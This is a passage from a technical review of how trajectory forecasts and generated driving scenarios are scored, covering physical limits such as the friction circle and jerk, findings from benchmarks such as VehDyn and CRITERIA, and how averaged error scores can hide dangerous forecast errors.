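| Constant velocity | 7.57 | 0% |
| Recurrent network with map | 5.44 | 43.5% |
| Nearest neighbour with map | 4.03 | 86.4% |
| LaneGCN, a network built around the lane map | 1.36 | 16.5% |
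| PRIME, their own model | 1.56 | 0% |

The least accurate model assumes that a car keeps its speed and direction, so it never predicted a turn and never broke the limit. At least 16.5% of the trajectories from the three unconstrained learned models failed.

PRIME uses a method from motion planning. It finds the lanes that a vehicle could follow, generates a large set of smooth trajectories along them, and discards any that exceed 33 m/s, 8 m/s² or the curvature limit. A neural network then scores the remaining candidates, which average 484. PRIME missed the endpoint by more than 2 m in 11.5% of cases, against 16.3% for LaneGCN, but its minADE was higher, at 1.22 m against 0.87 m. One likely reason for the higher minADE is that every candidate starts with zero acceleration, even if the real car is already braking.

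The 3 m limit is lenient. Song and colleagues put the minimum turning radius of an ordinary saloon at 4.5 to 6 m, so a forecast can turn far more tightly than the car could and still pass. But some failures are trivial, and Cui and colleagues found that most of theirs came from slow or stopping vehicles, where a tiny sideways shift between two points looks like a sharp turn.

### The friction circle

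At higher speeds, the tyres reach their limit long before the steering does. Tyres can push a car forwards, backwards or sideways, but the total force they can exert is limited. If a_x is the acceleration along the car's direction of travel and a_y the acceleration across it, the limit is:

√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here g is 9.81 m/s² and μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of how well the tyres grip the road. On a graph of a_x against a_y, the possible combinations fill a circle. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) takes a μ of 0.8 for dry asphalt from a textbook on tyre dynamics. Grip on wet roads varies with the surface, the tyres and the depth of water, so the μ of 0.5 in the next table is only an illustration.

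| Quantity | Dry road (μ = 0.8) | Wet road (μ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total acceleration | 7.8 m/s² | 4.9 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration still available while braking at 4 m/s² | 6.8 m/s² | 2.8 m/s² |
| Tightest bend at 10 m/s | 13 m radius | 20 m radius |
| Tightest bend at 30 m/s | 115 m radius | 183 m radius |

The last two rows follow from the sideways acceleration in a bend, which is v²/r. A turning-radius test covers little, because on a dry road friction becomes the stricter limit above about 5 m/s (17 km/h). If a forecast has a vehicle taking a bend of 3 m radius at 10 m/s, it passes the turning-radius test, but the vehicle would need a sideways acceleration of 33 m/s², more than four times what the tyres can provide.

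The friction test is hard to apply in practice because trajectory datasets seldom include the grip of the road. If a scorer assumes dry asphalt, a forecast of hard braking in the rain can pass even though no car could have braked that hard. *VehDyn* applies its own friction test to generated driving video.

### Limits on acceleration and jerk

Friction limits how hard a car can brake, but engine power usually limits how quickly it can speed up. A family car that takes 8 s to reach 100 km/h averages only 3.5 m/s². Cui et al. and Song et al. both allow up to 8 m/s² in either direction, which is realistic for emergency braking but high for speeding up.

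The highest possible jerk has no comparably simple formula. It depends on how quickly the brakes, steering and tyres respond. Jerk can reach 20 m/s³ in emergency braking. Comfort limits are far lower, and some researchers have used them to test physical realism.

In *Kinematics-aware Trajectory Generation and Prediction with Latent Stochastic Differential Modeling*, Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) counted any trajectory with a jerk above 0.9 m/s³ as a violation. They took this limit from a study of comfortable automated driving by Bae and colleagues, which places the threshold of discomfort between 0.3 and 0.9 m/s³. The violation rate was 26% for a purely learned generator, 8.7% for the model by Cui and colleagues and 5.0% for LK-SDE, the model by Jiao, Wang and colleagues. They present these violation rates as evidence of physical realism.

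The figures are better evidence of smoothness than of physical possibility. A driver who takes a full second to build up to braking at 4 m/s² produces a jerk of 4 m/s³, which would count as a violation. The calculated jerk is also very sensitive to small position errors. At 10 Hz, moving one point by 0.3 mm can change it by 0.9 m/s³, so nearly any raw recording would fail.

*CRITERIA* (Chen, Pourkeshavarz and Rasouli, 2023), a benchmark for trajectory predictors, uses the same study by Bae and colleagues to set a range for normal driving. A forecast passes if the average of its initial and final accelerations along the road is between −2 and 1.47 m/s². The test therefore rejects an emergency stop, and it can miss an impossible spike in acceleration in the middle of the forecast.

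Five predictors had pass rates between 91.8% and 93.5% on the test of physical possibility, with the most accurate, HiVT, the highest and the least accurate, TNT, the lowest. Their order reversed in a combined test that also required the car to stay on the road and follow the direction of its lane, which TNT passed 86.1% of the time and HiVT 81.2%. The main finding of *CRITERIA*, that the most accurate predictor can produce the least acceptable trajectories, therefore reflects where the cars went rather than how they accelerated. HiVT passed the lane-direction test alone only 54.6% of the time, and a combined test can't have a higher pass rate than one of its parts, so the separate and combined results must come from different samples or weightings.

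Mammen and colleagues limit sideways jerk to 5 m/s³, a value between a comfort limit and a physical one. They describe it as a limit of kinematic feasibility and credit it to ISO 11270, an international standard for lane-keeping assistance systems, but a car can easily exceed it. If a driver moves 3.5 m sideways into the next lane along a standard smooth curve (a polynomial of degree 5), the jerk peaks at 60 × 3.5 / T³, where T is the duration of the lane change. For a 3 s lane change, this is 7.8 m/s³, but the sideways acceleration peaks at only 2.2 m/s², less than a third of what a dry road allows.

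| Limit | Used by | Source or basis | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning radius of about 3 m | Cui and colleagues, Song and colleagues | Steering of a typical saloon | Physics, with a wide margin |
| Friction coefficient of 0.8 | Mammen and colleagues | Textbook on tyre dynamics | Physics, on a dry road |
| Acceleration of ±8 m/s² | Cui and colleagues, Song and colleagues | General characteristics of a saloon | Physics, for braking |
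| Sideways jerk of 5 m/s³ | Mammen and colleagues | ISO 11270 | Conduct of an assistance system |
| Sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² | Mammen and colleagues | Comfortable highway driving | Comfort |
| Acceleration of −2 to 1.47 m/s² | *CRITERIA* | Bae and colleagues | Normal driving |
| Jerk of 0.9 m/s³ | Jiao and colleagues | Bae and colleagues | Comfort |

Like mean jerk, comfort limits are suitable for judging a car's own planned trajectory but not forecasts of other vehicles, because those forecasts sometimes have to include an emergency stop.

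### A scenario generator and its training data

In October 2026, Mammen and colleagues tested models that generate artificial traffic manoeuvres, which engineers use to test driver-assistance and automated driving systems. An artificial manoeuvre has no recording of its own, so ADE and FDE cannot show whether it is realistic, but a feasibility test can show whether a car could perform it.

The main model was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each manoeuvre into ten numbers and rebuild it from them. Feeding in new sets of ten numbers produces new manoeuvres. The training data came from 1,735 hours of driving on German highways and contained about 44,600 manoeuvres by vehicles near the recording car. In a cut-in, the other vehicle moves into the recording car's lane, in a cut-out it leaves that lane, and in a cut-through it crosses several lanes in one movement.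 Each type has a left and a right version.

The generator outputs sideways position and forward speed at 100 time steps. The researchers calculated accelerations and sideways jerk from these values, then checked every trajectory against the friction circle and the limits of 3 m/s² and 5 m/s³. They also reported tests of forward acceleration and sideways speed, for which the paper gives no limits. These two tests must count towards the overall pass rate, because 15.7% of the recorded left cut-throughs failed overall, but at most 3.4% failed any one of the first three tests.

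| Test | Recorded left cut-throughs that pass | Generated left cut-throughs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Friction circle | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Sideways acceleration | 99.3% | 86.4% |
| Sideways jerk | **98.3%** | **76.6%** |
| Forward acceleration | 95.9% | 98.8% |
| Sideways speed | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| All five | 84.3% | 74.5% |

Almost a quarter of the generated left cut-throughs broke the jerk limit, compared with fewer than 2% of the recorded ones. The researchers suggest that this happened because the training data contained few cut-throughs and because calculating jerk amplifies small errors in the output. Other checks did not reveal the problem. A separate classifier, which sorted the generated manoeuvres by type, made no errors on left cut-throughs.

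The overall pass rate fell by only 9.8 percentage points, less than half the fall for jerk, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the change. The overall fall was smaller because many trajectories failed more than one test. At least 9.9% of the generated left cut-throughs failed on both jerk and sideways speed, and each of these counts only once in the overall rate.

### Why compare with the recorded pass rate?

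Mammen and colleagues do not expect even a perfect generator to pass every time, because real drivers sometimes exceed the test's limits. They therefore subtract the pass rate of the training data from that of the generated data. A result near zero means that the generator produces aggressive manoeuvres about as often as real drivers do. A strongly negative result suggests that the generator has failed to learn from the data, while a strongly positive one suggests that it is more cautious than the drivers it learned from. The difference was zero for left cut-outs, with 99.5% passing in both sets, +4.3 percentage points for right cut-ins and −5.1 for left cut-ins.

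Comparing how often generated and recorded trajectories exceed a limit is the right test for comfort limits. If 5% of real drivers change lanes abruptly, a generator that never does so produces test scenarios that are too easy. The comparison is less convincing for physical limits, because no real car can exceed them. If a recorded trajectory fails such a test, either the measurement or the limit is wrong.

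Measurement error seems to affect these results. Among the recorded right cut-throughs, 10.4% broke the friction limit but only 1.2% had a sideways acceleration above 3 m/s², so in at least 9.2% the car must have sped up or braked at more than 7.2 m/s². Emergency braking in one highway manoeuvre out of eleven is implausible, so errors in the recorded speeds probably explain most of these failures. The generator broke the friction limit in 11.8% of its right cut-throughs. This is close to faithful by the researchers' measure, but the generator may have reproduced faulty data. A fairer test would compare the generator with real drivers on the comfort limits and require no failures on the physical ones.

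The researchers also tested deliberately simple versions of three other kinds of generator, to show that the tests work on other designs. They used exiD, a set of drone recordings of German highway entries and exits. The table compares the change in overall pass rate with a score for how closely the distributions of speed, acceleration, jerk and sideways movement match those in real traffic.

| Generator | Distribution score (lower is better) | Change in pass rate (points) |
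|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 2.9 | +10.9 |
| Generative adversarial network | 7.7 | −85.6 |
| Transformer | 9.2 | −85.9 |
| Recurrent network | 9.5 | −64.9 |

The autoencoder did best on both measures. The recurrent network had the worst distribution score, but its pass rate fell less than that of the adversarial network or the transformer. A set of trajectories can match real traffic fairly well overall even if most of them break at least one limit.

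### How a kinematic layer turns controls into positions

A kinematic layer, like the one in *TPK*, builds limits into the predictor. In the earlier model by Cui and colleagues, the controls for each time step are an acceleration a, kept within ±8 m/s², and a steering angle γ, kept within ±45°. The layer uses them to update the car's position (x, y), heading ψ and speed v:

β = arctan( l_r / (l_f + l_r) · tan γ )

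x ← x + v cos(ψ + β) Δt

y ← y + v sin(ψ + β) Δt

ψ ← ψ + (v / l_r) sin β · Δt

v ← v + a Δt

The distances from the car's centre to its front and rear axles are l_f and l_r, and β is the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which its centre moves. All the updates use the speed and heading from the start of the step.

Suppose both distances are 1.4 m, and a car heading along the x axis at 10 m/s brakes at 2 m/s² with its wheels turned 10° to the left. After 0.1 s it has moved 1.00 m forwards and 0.09 m to the left, its heading has changed by 3.6° and its speed is 9.8 m/s. The next step starts from these values.

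Because every step is an ordinary formula, training can trace an error in position back to the controls that caused it. The network can therefore learn from recorded positions, without any record of how the driver steered.

The layer guarantees that the forecast starts from the car's estimated present state, that acceleration and steering stay within their ranges, and that the car never slides sideways. It does not guarantee that the tyres have enough grip for the predicted motion. In the example, turning the wheels 10° at 10 m/s requires a sideways acceleration of 6.3 m/s², which is possible on a dry road. The same angle at 20 m/s requires 25 m/s², more than three times the dry limit, but the layer still allows it. The layer also does not limit jerk. At 10 Hz, the predicted acceleration could go from −8 to 8 m/s² in one step, a jerk of 160 m/s³.

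Su, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporally-Continuous Probabilistic Prediction using Polynomial Trajectory Parameterization*, used a version of the layer with a stricter turning limit, equivalent to a minimum radius of 5 m, but found that a considerable number of its trajectories still had unfeasible sideways accelerations. On a dry road, a 5 m limit prevents such accelerations only below about 6 m/s.

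A designer could close the gap by making the steering limit depend on speed. The friction circle gives the highest permitted curvature as √((μg)² − a²) / v². The predictor would still need an estimate of μ, and too low an estimate would rule out emergency manoeuvres the car could perform.

### Polynomial forecasts

Su and colleagues mainly proposed predicting each trajectory as a polynomial in time, which rules out jitter without a model of the car. Position accuracy barely changed. For vehicles, the error at 4 s was 0.563 m with degree-2 polynomials and 0.565 m with a list of points. But most of the trajectories predicted as points had impossible peak accelerations, while the peak accelerations of the polynomials were close to the recorded ones.

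However, a smooth polynomial can still be infeasible. Cui and colleagues found that 20.8% of their own degree-2 forecasts broke the turning limit. The two results are compatible because one study measured acceleration and the other curvature. A degree-2 polynomial has constant acceleration, so a car that brakes at 2 m/s² from 6 m/s is predicted to stop after 3 s and then move backwards. Cui and colleagues saw such a forecast for a car stopping at a red light.

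### Physics-aware predictors in 2025 and 2026

*TPK* is one of several recent predictors with a kinematic layer. *X-TRACK* (Chugh, Neumeier and Dorn, 2025) describes another, a network that forecasts highway traffic 5 s ahead by predicting acceleration and yaw rate, the rate at which a car's heading changes. The network limits acceleration to ±9 m/s² and yaw rate to ±71.26° per second so that the vehicle can follow the predicted path.

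These limits still allow a lot of physically impossible motion. At 30 m/s, a yaw rate of 71° per second requires a sideways acceleration of 37 m/s², nearly five times the dry-road limit. Braking at 9 m/s² also requires more grip than a μ of 0.8 provides. Chugh and colleagues credit that figure to a study of the driving styles people prefer in automated cars, which is an odd source for a physical limit.

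The effect of a kinematic layer on accuracy varies widely between studies. The figures below can be compared within each row but not between rows.

| Study and recordings | Position error measured | Without the layer (m) | With the layer (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Uber data | Error at 6 s | 4.25 | 4.21 |
| Su and colleagues, Uber data | Error at 4 s | 0.565 | 0.575 |
| Chugh and colleagues, highD | ADE over 5 s | 1.14 | 0.56 |
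| Chugh and colleagues, NGSIM | ADE over 5 s | 1.99 | 2.11 |
| Baden and colleagues, Argoverse 2 | minADE over 6 s | 0.82 | 1.05 |

A plausible explanation is that the layer adds little error when the recorded motion obeys the laws of motion. Cui and colleagues produced their reference trajectories with a tracker that used the same equations as their layer, so the recordings already fitted the model. Like Baden and colleagues, Chugh and colleagues suggest that an unconstrained network achieves lower error by fitting faults in the recordings, which are much more common in NGSIM than in highD.

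Their comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer, though. The version with the layer received past accelerations and yaw rates and was also trained to match the recorded values, while the other version received positions, speeds and accelerations. There were also about six times as many highD scenarios as NGSIM ones. The paper reports only displacement errors, so it doesn't show how many impossible trajectories the layer prevented or how many remained.

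In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn (2026) add estimates of uncertainty. The network predicts a range of likely accelerations and yaw rates, draws many samples from it and runs each one through the kinematic layer. The average of the resulting positions is the forecast, and their spread indicates its uncertainty. A version that combines several separately trained networks was more accurate on highD than the original.

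Averaging the samples can undo part of what the layer guarantees. The average trajectory still obeys the friction limit, because its acceleration is the average of the sampled accelerations and so cannot exceed the largest of them, but it may break the turning limit. If one sample makes a U-turn to the left and another makes the same U-turn to the right, their average drives straight ahead, stops and comes straight back without turning round. The effect should be small on a highway, where the samples all point in nearly the same direction, but it could be serious at a junction.

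## What the five scores show when read together

The five scores respond to different mistakes, so together they can help identify what a model got wrong. The table gives all five for six errors over a 3 s horizon, assuming a noise-free recording and using the scalar forms of speed, acceleration and jerk. In the fourth row, the car drives straight at 10 m/s while the forecast has it turn along a circle of 20 m radius at the same speed. The last two rows are the earlier examples of a forecast that oscillates by 10 cm and one that has the correct braking, but half a second late.

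| Error in the forecast | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Speed error (m/s) | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Jerk error (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant offset of 1 m | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed wrong by 1 m/s | 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceleration wrong by 1 m/s² | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Turn predicted, car goes straight on | 7.2 | 21.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jitter | 0.064 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.5 | 16 |
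| Braking half a second late | 0.76 | 3.0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.67 |

A constant offset suggests mismatched reference points more than poor forecasting. If the model predicts the position of the rear axle and the log records the centre of the car, every forecast for a car with axles 2.8 m apart will be about 1.4 m out. A steady speed error suggests that the model started from the wrong speed. A steady acceleration error can produce the same ADE as a steady speed error but a higher FDE. A model makes this kind of error if it assumes a constant speed for a car that is already braking or pulling away.

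The wrong turn has by far the largest position errors, but its scalar speed, acceleration and jerk errors are all zero because the predicted and real cars both travel at a steady 10 m/s. After 3 s, the predicted car has driven 30 m along the circle and turned through 86°. It is 20 m ahead of its starting point and 18.6 m to the side, while the real car is 30 m straight ahead, so the two are 21.1 m apart. Compared as vectors, their velocities differ by 7.2 m/s on average, their accelerations by 10²/20 = 5 m/s² and their jerks by 2.5 m/s³. A large FDE with small scalar errors therefore suggests that the model predicted the wrong route at about the right speed.

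A separate score for turning would reveal this mistake. According to *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which assesses how realistic simulated traffic is, defines acceleration as the change in scalar speed but also scores how fast each vehicle turns. In this example, the turning rate is wrong by 29° per second. *DriveCode* reports a heading error as well as position and speed errors, and the heading error here would average 43°.

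Jitter produces the opposite pattern, with tiny position errors and a large jerk error, which suggests that the model predicts each point too independently of its neighbours. With late braking, FDE is about four times ADE. This ratio is higher than a steady acceleration error gives, because the forecast was exact for the first second. A high ratio suggests that the model mistimed or missed an event partway through the horizon.

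Swapping the forecast and the recording leaves all five scores unchanged, so some different errors have the same scores. Braking predicted half a second early scores the same as braking predicted half a second late, and a predicted turn that the driver did not make scores the same as a turn that the model missed. Jitter in the forecast also scores the same as noise in the recording, though researchers can check for jitter by calculating the jerk of the forecast alone. They can tell early braking from late by averaging predicted minus recorded speed, which is negative when braking is predicted early and positive when it is predicted late.

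### Twelve video models in VehDyn

Real models make several of these errors at once, so only experiments can show whether a model that does well on position also does well on motion. The fullest test so far is *VehDyn*, from September 2026. It links a driving simulator, which renders the video, to a program that calculates how a vehicle's tyres, suspension and mass respond. *VehDyn* covers all 10,080 combinations of five vehicles, four speeds from 20 to 108 km/h, four friction coefficients from 0.85 (dry asphalt) to 0.50 (wet stone), three manoeuvres, 14 scenes and three sun heights.

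Twelve video models then generated clips of the same kinds of situation, and the researchers compared the motion in each clip with the known states at three levels. The first is position, and the second is velocity and attitude (how far the vehicle rolls, pitches and turns). The third, which they call dynamic consistency, combines the share of frames within the friction limit with three measures of how the motion changes when one physical condition changes. The table shows results for five of the models and for the real simulator footage after the same recovery process.

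| Video | ADE (m) | Forward speed error in braking (m/s) | Frames within the friction limit | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator footage | 0.51 | 0.90 | 90% | 72% |
| LTX-Video 2.5 | 1.67 | 3.22 | 69% | 56% |
| DrivingWorld | 1.91 | 1.42 | 69% | 71% |
| CogVideoX 1.5 | 2.80 | 5.68 | 74% | 58% |
| Wan 2.2 | 3.62 | 9.06 | 60% | 57% |
| Epona | 5.78 | 2.47 | 39% | 67% |

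The rankings of the 12 models at each level agree only in part. The Spearman correlation (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones) is 0.78 between the position level and the velocity-and-attitude level, but only 0.34 between position and dynamic consistency. With 12 models, a correlation of 0.34 could easily be due to chance.

The paper reports that, on position, 10 of the 12 models came within 20% of ground truth (the score of the simulator footage), although its table of position scores shows 11. Forward speed errors ranged from 1.4 to 9.1 m/s, and no model reached 92% of ground truth on dynamic consistency.

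The position results are near-perfect largely because of scaling. The researchers converted ADE to a score that falls from 1 at 0.14 m to 0 at 23.9 m, the 1st and 99th percentiles of the errors in their evaluation. Epona scores 0.76 on this scale, although its ADE is 11 times that of the simulator footage. If the score reached zero at 7 m, just above the worst model's ADE, only LTX-Video's ADE score would be within 20% of ground truth's. The researchers did not rescale the dynamic-consistency measures because these already run from 0 to 1.

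### Friction limits and the response to friction

CogVideoX had the most frames within the friction limit. But when one physical condition changed, its motion changed in the right direction only 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Epona had the fewest frames within the limit and the second-highest share of changes in the right direction.

These results are compatible because the friction test sets a maximum for each clip, whereas a correct response to the road surface is a difference between two clips. A generated car that always brakes at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s stays within the limits of 8.3 m/s² on dry asphalt and 4.9 m/s² on wet stone, but it takes 50 m to stop on both. A car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow would take 24 m on the asphalt and 41 m on the stone. A generated car that stops in 20 m on the asphalt and 33 m on the stone correctly takes longer on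 the slippery road, but both stops are physically impossible.

The benchmark does not isolate the effect of friction, because its direction measure pools changes in friction with changes in speed and vehicle type. A model could therefore do fairly well by responding to speed and ignoring the road surface. All four driving models, including DrivingWorld and Epona, also received the car's motion as an input, so some of their correct responses may come from following that input.

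*VehDyn* also differs from the five scores in using RMSE for motion. It has no jerk score and tests one vehicle without traffic. Errors in recovering motion from video make 10% of the frames in the simulator footage appear to break the friction limit. Ten of the 12 models had a lower pitch error than the real footage, so the pitch comparison probably measures the recovery software more than the models.

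### What a report of the five scores must state

Two reports are comparable only if both give the settings behind their scores, including how the researchers averaged errors over time. Many studies of the nuScenes driving dataset predict six positions at intervals of 0.5 s and report one average error, but *MOVER* (2026) describes two ways to calculate it. One takes the mean of the errors at exactly 1, 2 and 3 s. The other first averages all the errors up to 1 s, up to 2 s and up to 3 s, then takes the mean of those three averages. The two points in the first second count in all three averages, so the six points have weights of 11, 11, 5, 5, 2 and 2 out of 36. This gives the first second 61% of the weight and the last second 11%.

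For a forecast with a constant speed error of 1 m/s, the first method gives 2.0 m, the second gives 1.25 m, and ordinary ADE over the same six points gives 1.75 m. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) reports that the learned planner of UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, had an error of 0.947 m by the first method and 0.648 m by the second. One hand-written planner had about the same error by the first method (0.949 m) but a 17% lower error by the second (0.540 m). The hand-written planner starts from the car's measured speed, which probably keeps its early errors small.

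A longer horizon can raise some of the five scores and lower others. If the late-braking forecast ran for 6 s instead of 3 s, with the car still braking at the end, its ADE would rise from 0.76 to 3.4 m. Its jerk error would fall from 2.67 to 1.33 m/s³, because the same one second of wrong jerk would be averaged over twice the time.

A report also needs to state the sampling interval Δt and the filter, since a mistake in either can distort jerk values. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator test, took its comfort limits from nuPlan, another driving benchmark. nuPlan's developers had calibrated those limits on human driving recorded at 10 Hz. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's code assumed 10 Hz although the simulator logs at 20 Hz, which made every jerk value wrong by a factor of two. The code also smoothed over a shorter window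 than nuPlan's, which left more noise in the jerk. As a result, some stretches of driving failed limits that a human driver would have met.

Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found another fault in the same comfort score. The score is the share of one-second segments that are comfortable, and a stationary car always counts as comfortable. Across eight models, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time the car spent standing still. The five scores have a similar weakness when many of the recorded vehicles are parked, so it helps to report results for moving vehicles separately.

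As the wrong turn shows, researchers must state whether their motion errors use scalars or vectors. They must also state which of the K trajectories they scored, because three different rules have been defended as the practical one. *GContextFormer* (2025) scores the best of the most probable trajectories, because later software can use whichever is most suitable. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* (2025) scores only the most probable one, so that an application can plan for the likeliest future. Chen and colleagues average all 20. The first argument is the weakest, because the best trajectory can be identified only after the vehicle has moved.

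Mean scores should be reported with percentiles because means don't show how errors are distributed across cars. Suppose one model overestimates every car's speed by 1 m/s, while another is exact for nine cars in ten and overestimates the tenth car's speed by 10 m/s. Over 3 s, all five mean scores are the same for both models, including an ADE of 1.5 m. But the 95th percentile of ADE is 1.5 m for the first model and 15 m for the second.

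The errors of real predictors also have long tails. *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model* (2025) reports a network with a mean minADE of 0.374 m and a 99.9th percentile of 10.04 m. The paper's training method, which concentrates on rare cases, reduced these to 0.272 m and 3.02 m. For the 1% of cases that were hardest for the original network, the mean error fell from 7.38 m to 2.29 m. If all these figures cover the same vehicles, that 1% accounts for half the improvement in the mean.

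Choosing the hard cases by the old model's errors biases the comparison in favour of the new model, because some of those errors were due to chance and would not recur. Comparing a percentile of each model's own errors avoids this bias. So does comparing the mean error over each model's worst cases, which *GContextFormer* reports for the worst 20%.

### Combining the scores into one number

Combining the five scores into one number would make models easier to rank, but someone would have to decide how many metres of ADE count as much as 1 m/s³ of jerk error. Recorded trajectories can't settle this, because they don't show how much harm each kind of error would cause. The choice of weights can change the ranking. In the table of patterns, the forecast with jitter has lower ADE, FDE and speed error than the forecast with a 1 m/s speed error, but higher acceleration and jerk errors. It wins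 three to two if each score is worth one point, but loses four to three if acceleration and jerk count double.

Equal weights are also a choice. *RiskFlow* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenes for testing, uses a realism score that averages four errors equally: ADE, FDE, the share of vehicle positions off the road, and a combined Wasserstein distance for forward acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk. The two position errors, ADE and FDE, therefore have half the weight, while jerk is one of three quantities in a measure that has a quarter.

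*RiskFlow* rescales each error from 0 for the best result to 1 for the worst before averaging. This puts different units on a common scale, but it can make the ranking of two models depend on a third. Suppose model P has an ADE of 1.0 m and a jerk error of 3 m/s³, while model Q has 1.4 m and 2 m/s³. If the third model has 3.0 m and 3 m/s³, the average rescaled error is 0.5 for P and 0.1 for Q, so Q ranks higher. If the third model has 1.4 m and 12 m/s³, the averages are 0.05 for P and 0.5 for Q, so P ranks higher. *RiskFlow* uses the same extremes throughout its own experiments, but a later study with other models would have different ones.

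A score can also have much less influence than its weight suggests. Part of NAVSIM's combined score is an average of progress, time to collision and comfort with weights of 5, 5 and 2, though one planner was trained with weights of 6, 4 and 2. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that plans failed the pass-or-fail comfort test in only 0.14% of evaluations, so the test hardly affected the ranking. Training the planner ReCogDrive-2B to raise the combined score increased it from 0.863 to 0.905 but more than tripled the jitter in the planned heading. However, similar training of another planner, NoRD, raised its score and reduced its jitter.

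*VehDyn* gives its three levels equal weight and calls this "an explicit design choice". Doubling the weight of position would move LTX-Video from third place to second, though DrivingWorld would stay first. The overall score agreed well with the ratings of 50 people (a correlation of 0.86), but they rated each level separately, so their ratings cannot show how much each level should count. In the 2025 Waymo simulation challenge, each of the four motion measures had a weight of 0.05. The organisers revise the measures and weights every year, according to *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), so totals from different years are not comparable.

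Researchers who have to publish a single number can at least test how much the weights affect the ranking. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, recalculates its ranking of 11 models with different weights and ways of combining the scores, and reports that the ranking is stable under reasonable alternatives. This check can show whether a ranking depends on arbitrary weights, but it cannot show that any set of weights is right, so readers still need the separate scores.

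## Dangerous mistakes that the scores do not register

A low score means that a forecast was close to the recording, but it could still be unsafe for a planner to act on the forecast, because the danger of an error depends on more than its size.

### Errors of the same size in opposite directions

An automated car is following another car that is travelling at 20 m/s and braking at a steady 2 m/s². One forecast has the lead car braking at 1 m/s² and another has it braking at 3 m/s². Over 3 s their scores are identical:

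| Forecast braking | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Speed error (m/s) | Acceleration error (m/s²) | Jerk error (m/s³) | Predicted position at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 m too far ahead |
| 3 m/s² | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 m too far back |

Only the first forecast overstates the gap. If the planner uses it and aims to be 4 m behind the lead car after 3 s, the two cars collide. If the planner uses the second forecast with the same aim, the actual gap is 8.5 m. A real planner would update its forecast many times in those 3 s, but an overstated gap would still make it start braking later than it should.

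Along a straight road, reversing the direction of every position error leaves all five scores unchanged. Let e_t = ŝ_t − s_t be the predicted position minus the recorded one. Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of |e_t|, and final displacement error (FDE) is |e_T|. Speed, acceleration and jerk are weighted sums of successive positions, so their errors are the same weighted sums of e_t. Replacing every e_t with −e_t changes the signs of all these errors but not their absolute values.

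Reporting the average signed error helps only a little, because errors of +4.5 m and −4.5 m cancel. Which sign is dangerous also depends on the situation. If the automated car is about to pull out in front of a car approaching from behind in the next lane, the forecast that predicts too much braking overstates the gap.

Direction also matters when researchers score a car's own planned trajectory. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took 151 difficult scenes from Waymo's end-to-end dataset and checked whether each planner's departure from the expert's trajectory added a threat. Of the three planners tested, Poutine had the lowest ADE (2.44 m) and added at least one threat in 65% of scenes, while RAP had the highest (2.62 m) and did so in 51%. This suggests that planners with nearly the same ADE can differ considerably in risk, but because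 the ADEs differ by only 7%, it is poor evidence that a lower ADE makes driving worse. The study's 32 categories of threat include low-quality driving. Threats of collision appeared in 17% of Poutine's scenes and 9% of RAP's.

### Rare braking and the median

A car travelling at 20 m/s has a 90% chance of keeping its speed and a 10% chance of braking at 6 m/s². After 3 s the two outcomes are 27 m apart. A model that always predicts steady speed is wrong by 27 m one time in ten, so its expected final displacement error (FDE) is 2.7 m, compared with 24.3 m for a model that always predicts braking.

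A forecast of partial braking also scores worse than one of no braking. If the forecast places the car x metres short of the steady-speed position, the expected error is 0.9x + 0.1(27 − x) = 2.7 + 0.8x, which is lowest when x is zero. As long as the probability of braking is below 50%, the best single forecast by this score contains no braking.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) explains that the median of the possible outcomes minimises the expected absolute error, while the mean minimises the expected squared error. In its simulation of a volatile asset price, a forecaster who knew the true process and predicted the mean each day had an average absolute error of 0.97. A "pessimist" who predicted 0.05 every day had a lower error, 0.96. The better-informed forecaster did worse because they predicted the mean; predicting the median would have reduced their error to 0.86.

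Switching to squared error would not solve the driving problem. The best-scoring forecast would then be the mean, which places the car 2.7 m behind the steady-speed position. This corresponds to braking at 0.6 m/s², which the car never does.

Gneiting also describes scores that penalise errors in one direction more heavily. If the penalty per metre is 0.8 for overstating the lead car's position and 0.2 for understating it, the two lead-car forecasts score 3.6 and 0.9 at 3 s, and the dangerous one is clearly worse. The best forecast under this score is the 20th percentile of the car's possible positions. But with a 10% chance of braking, the 20th percentile is still the position at steady speed. A forecast of braking scores better only if the penalty for overstating the position is more than nine times the penalty for understating it. Somebody has to choose that ratio, and reverse it for vehicles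 approaching from behind.

### Forecasts with probabilities

A predictor can return both steady speed, with a probability of 0.9, and braking, with a probability of 0.1. The minFDE is then zero whichever happens. This largely removes the incentive to leave out the braking, and the predicted chance of braking is a reason for the planner to leave more room.

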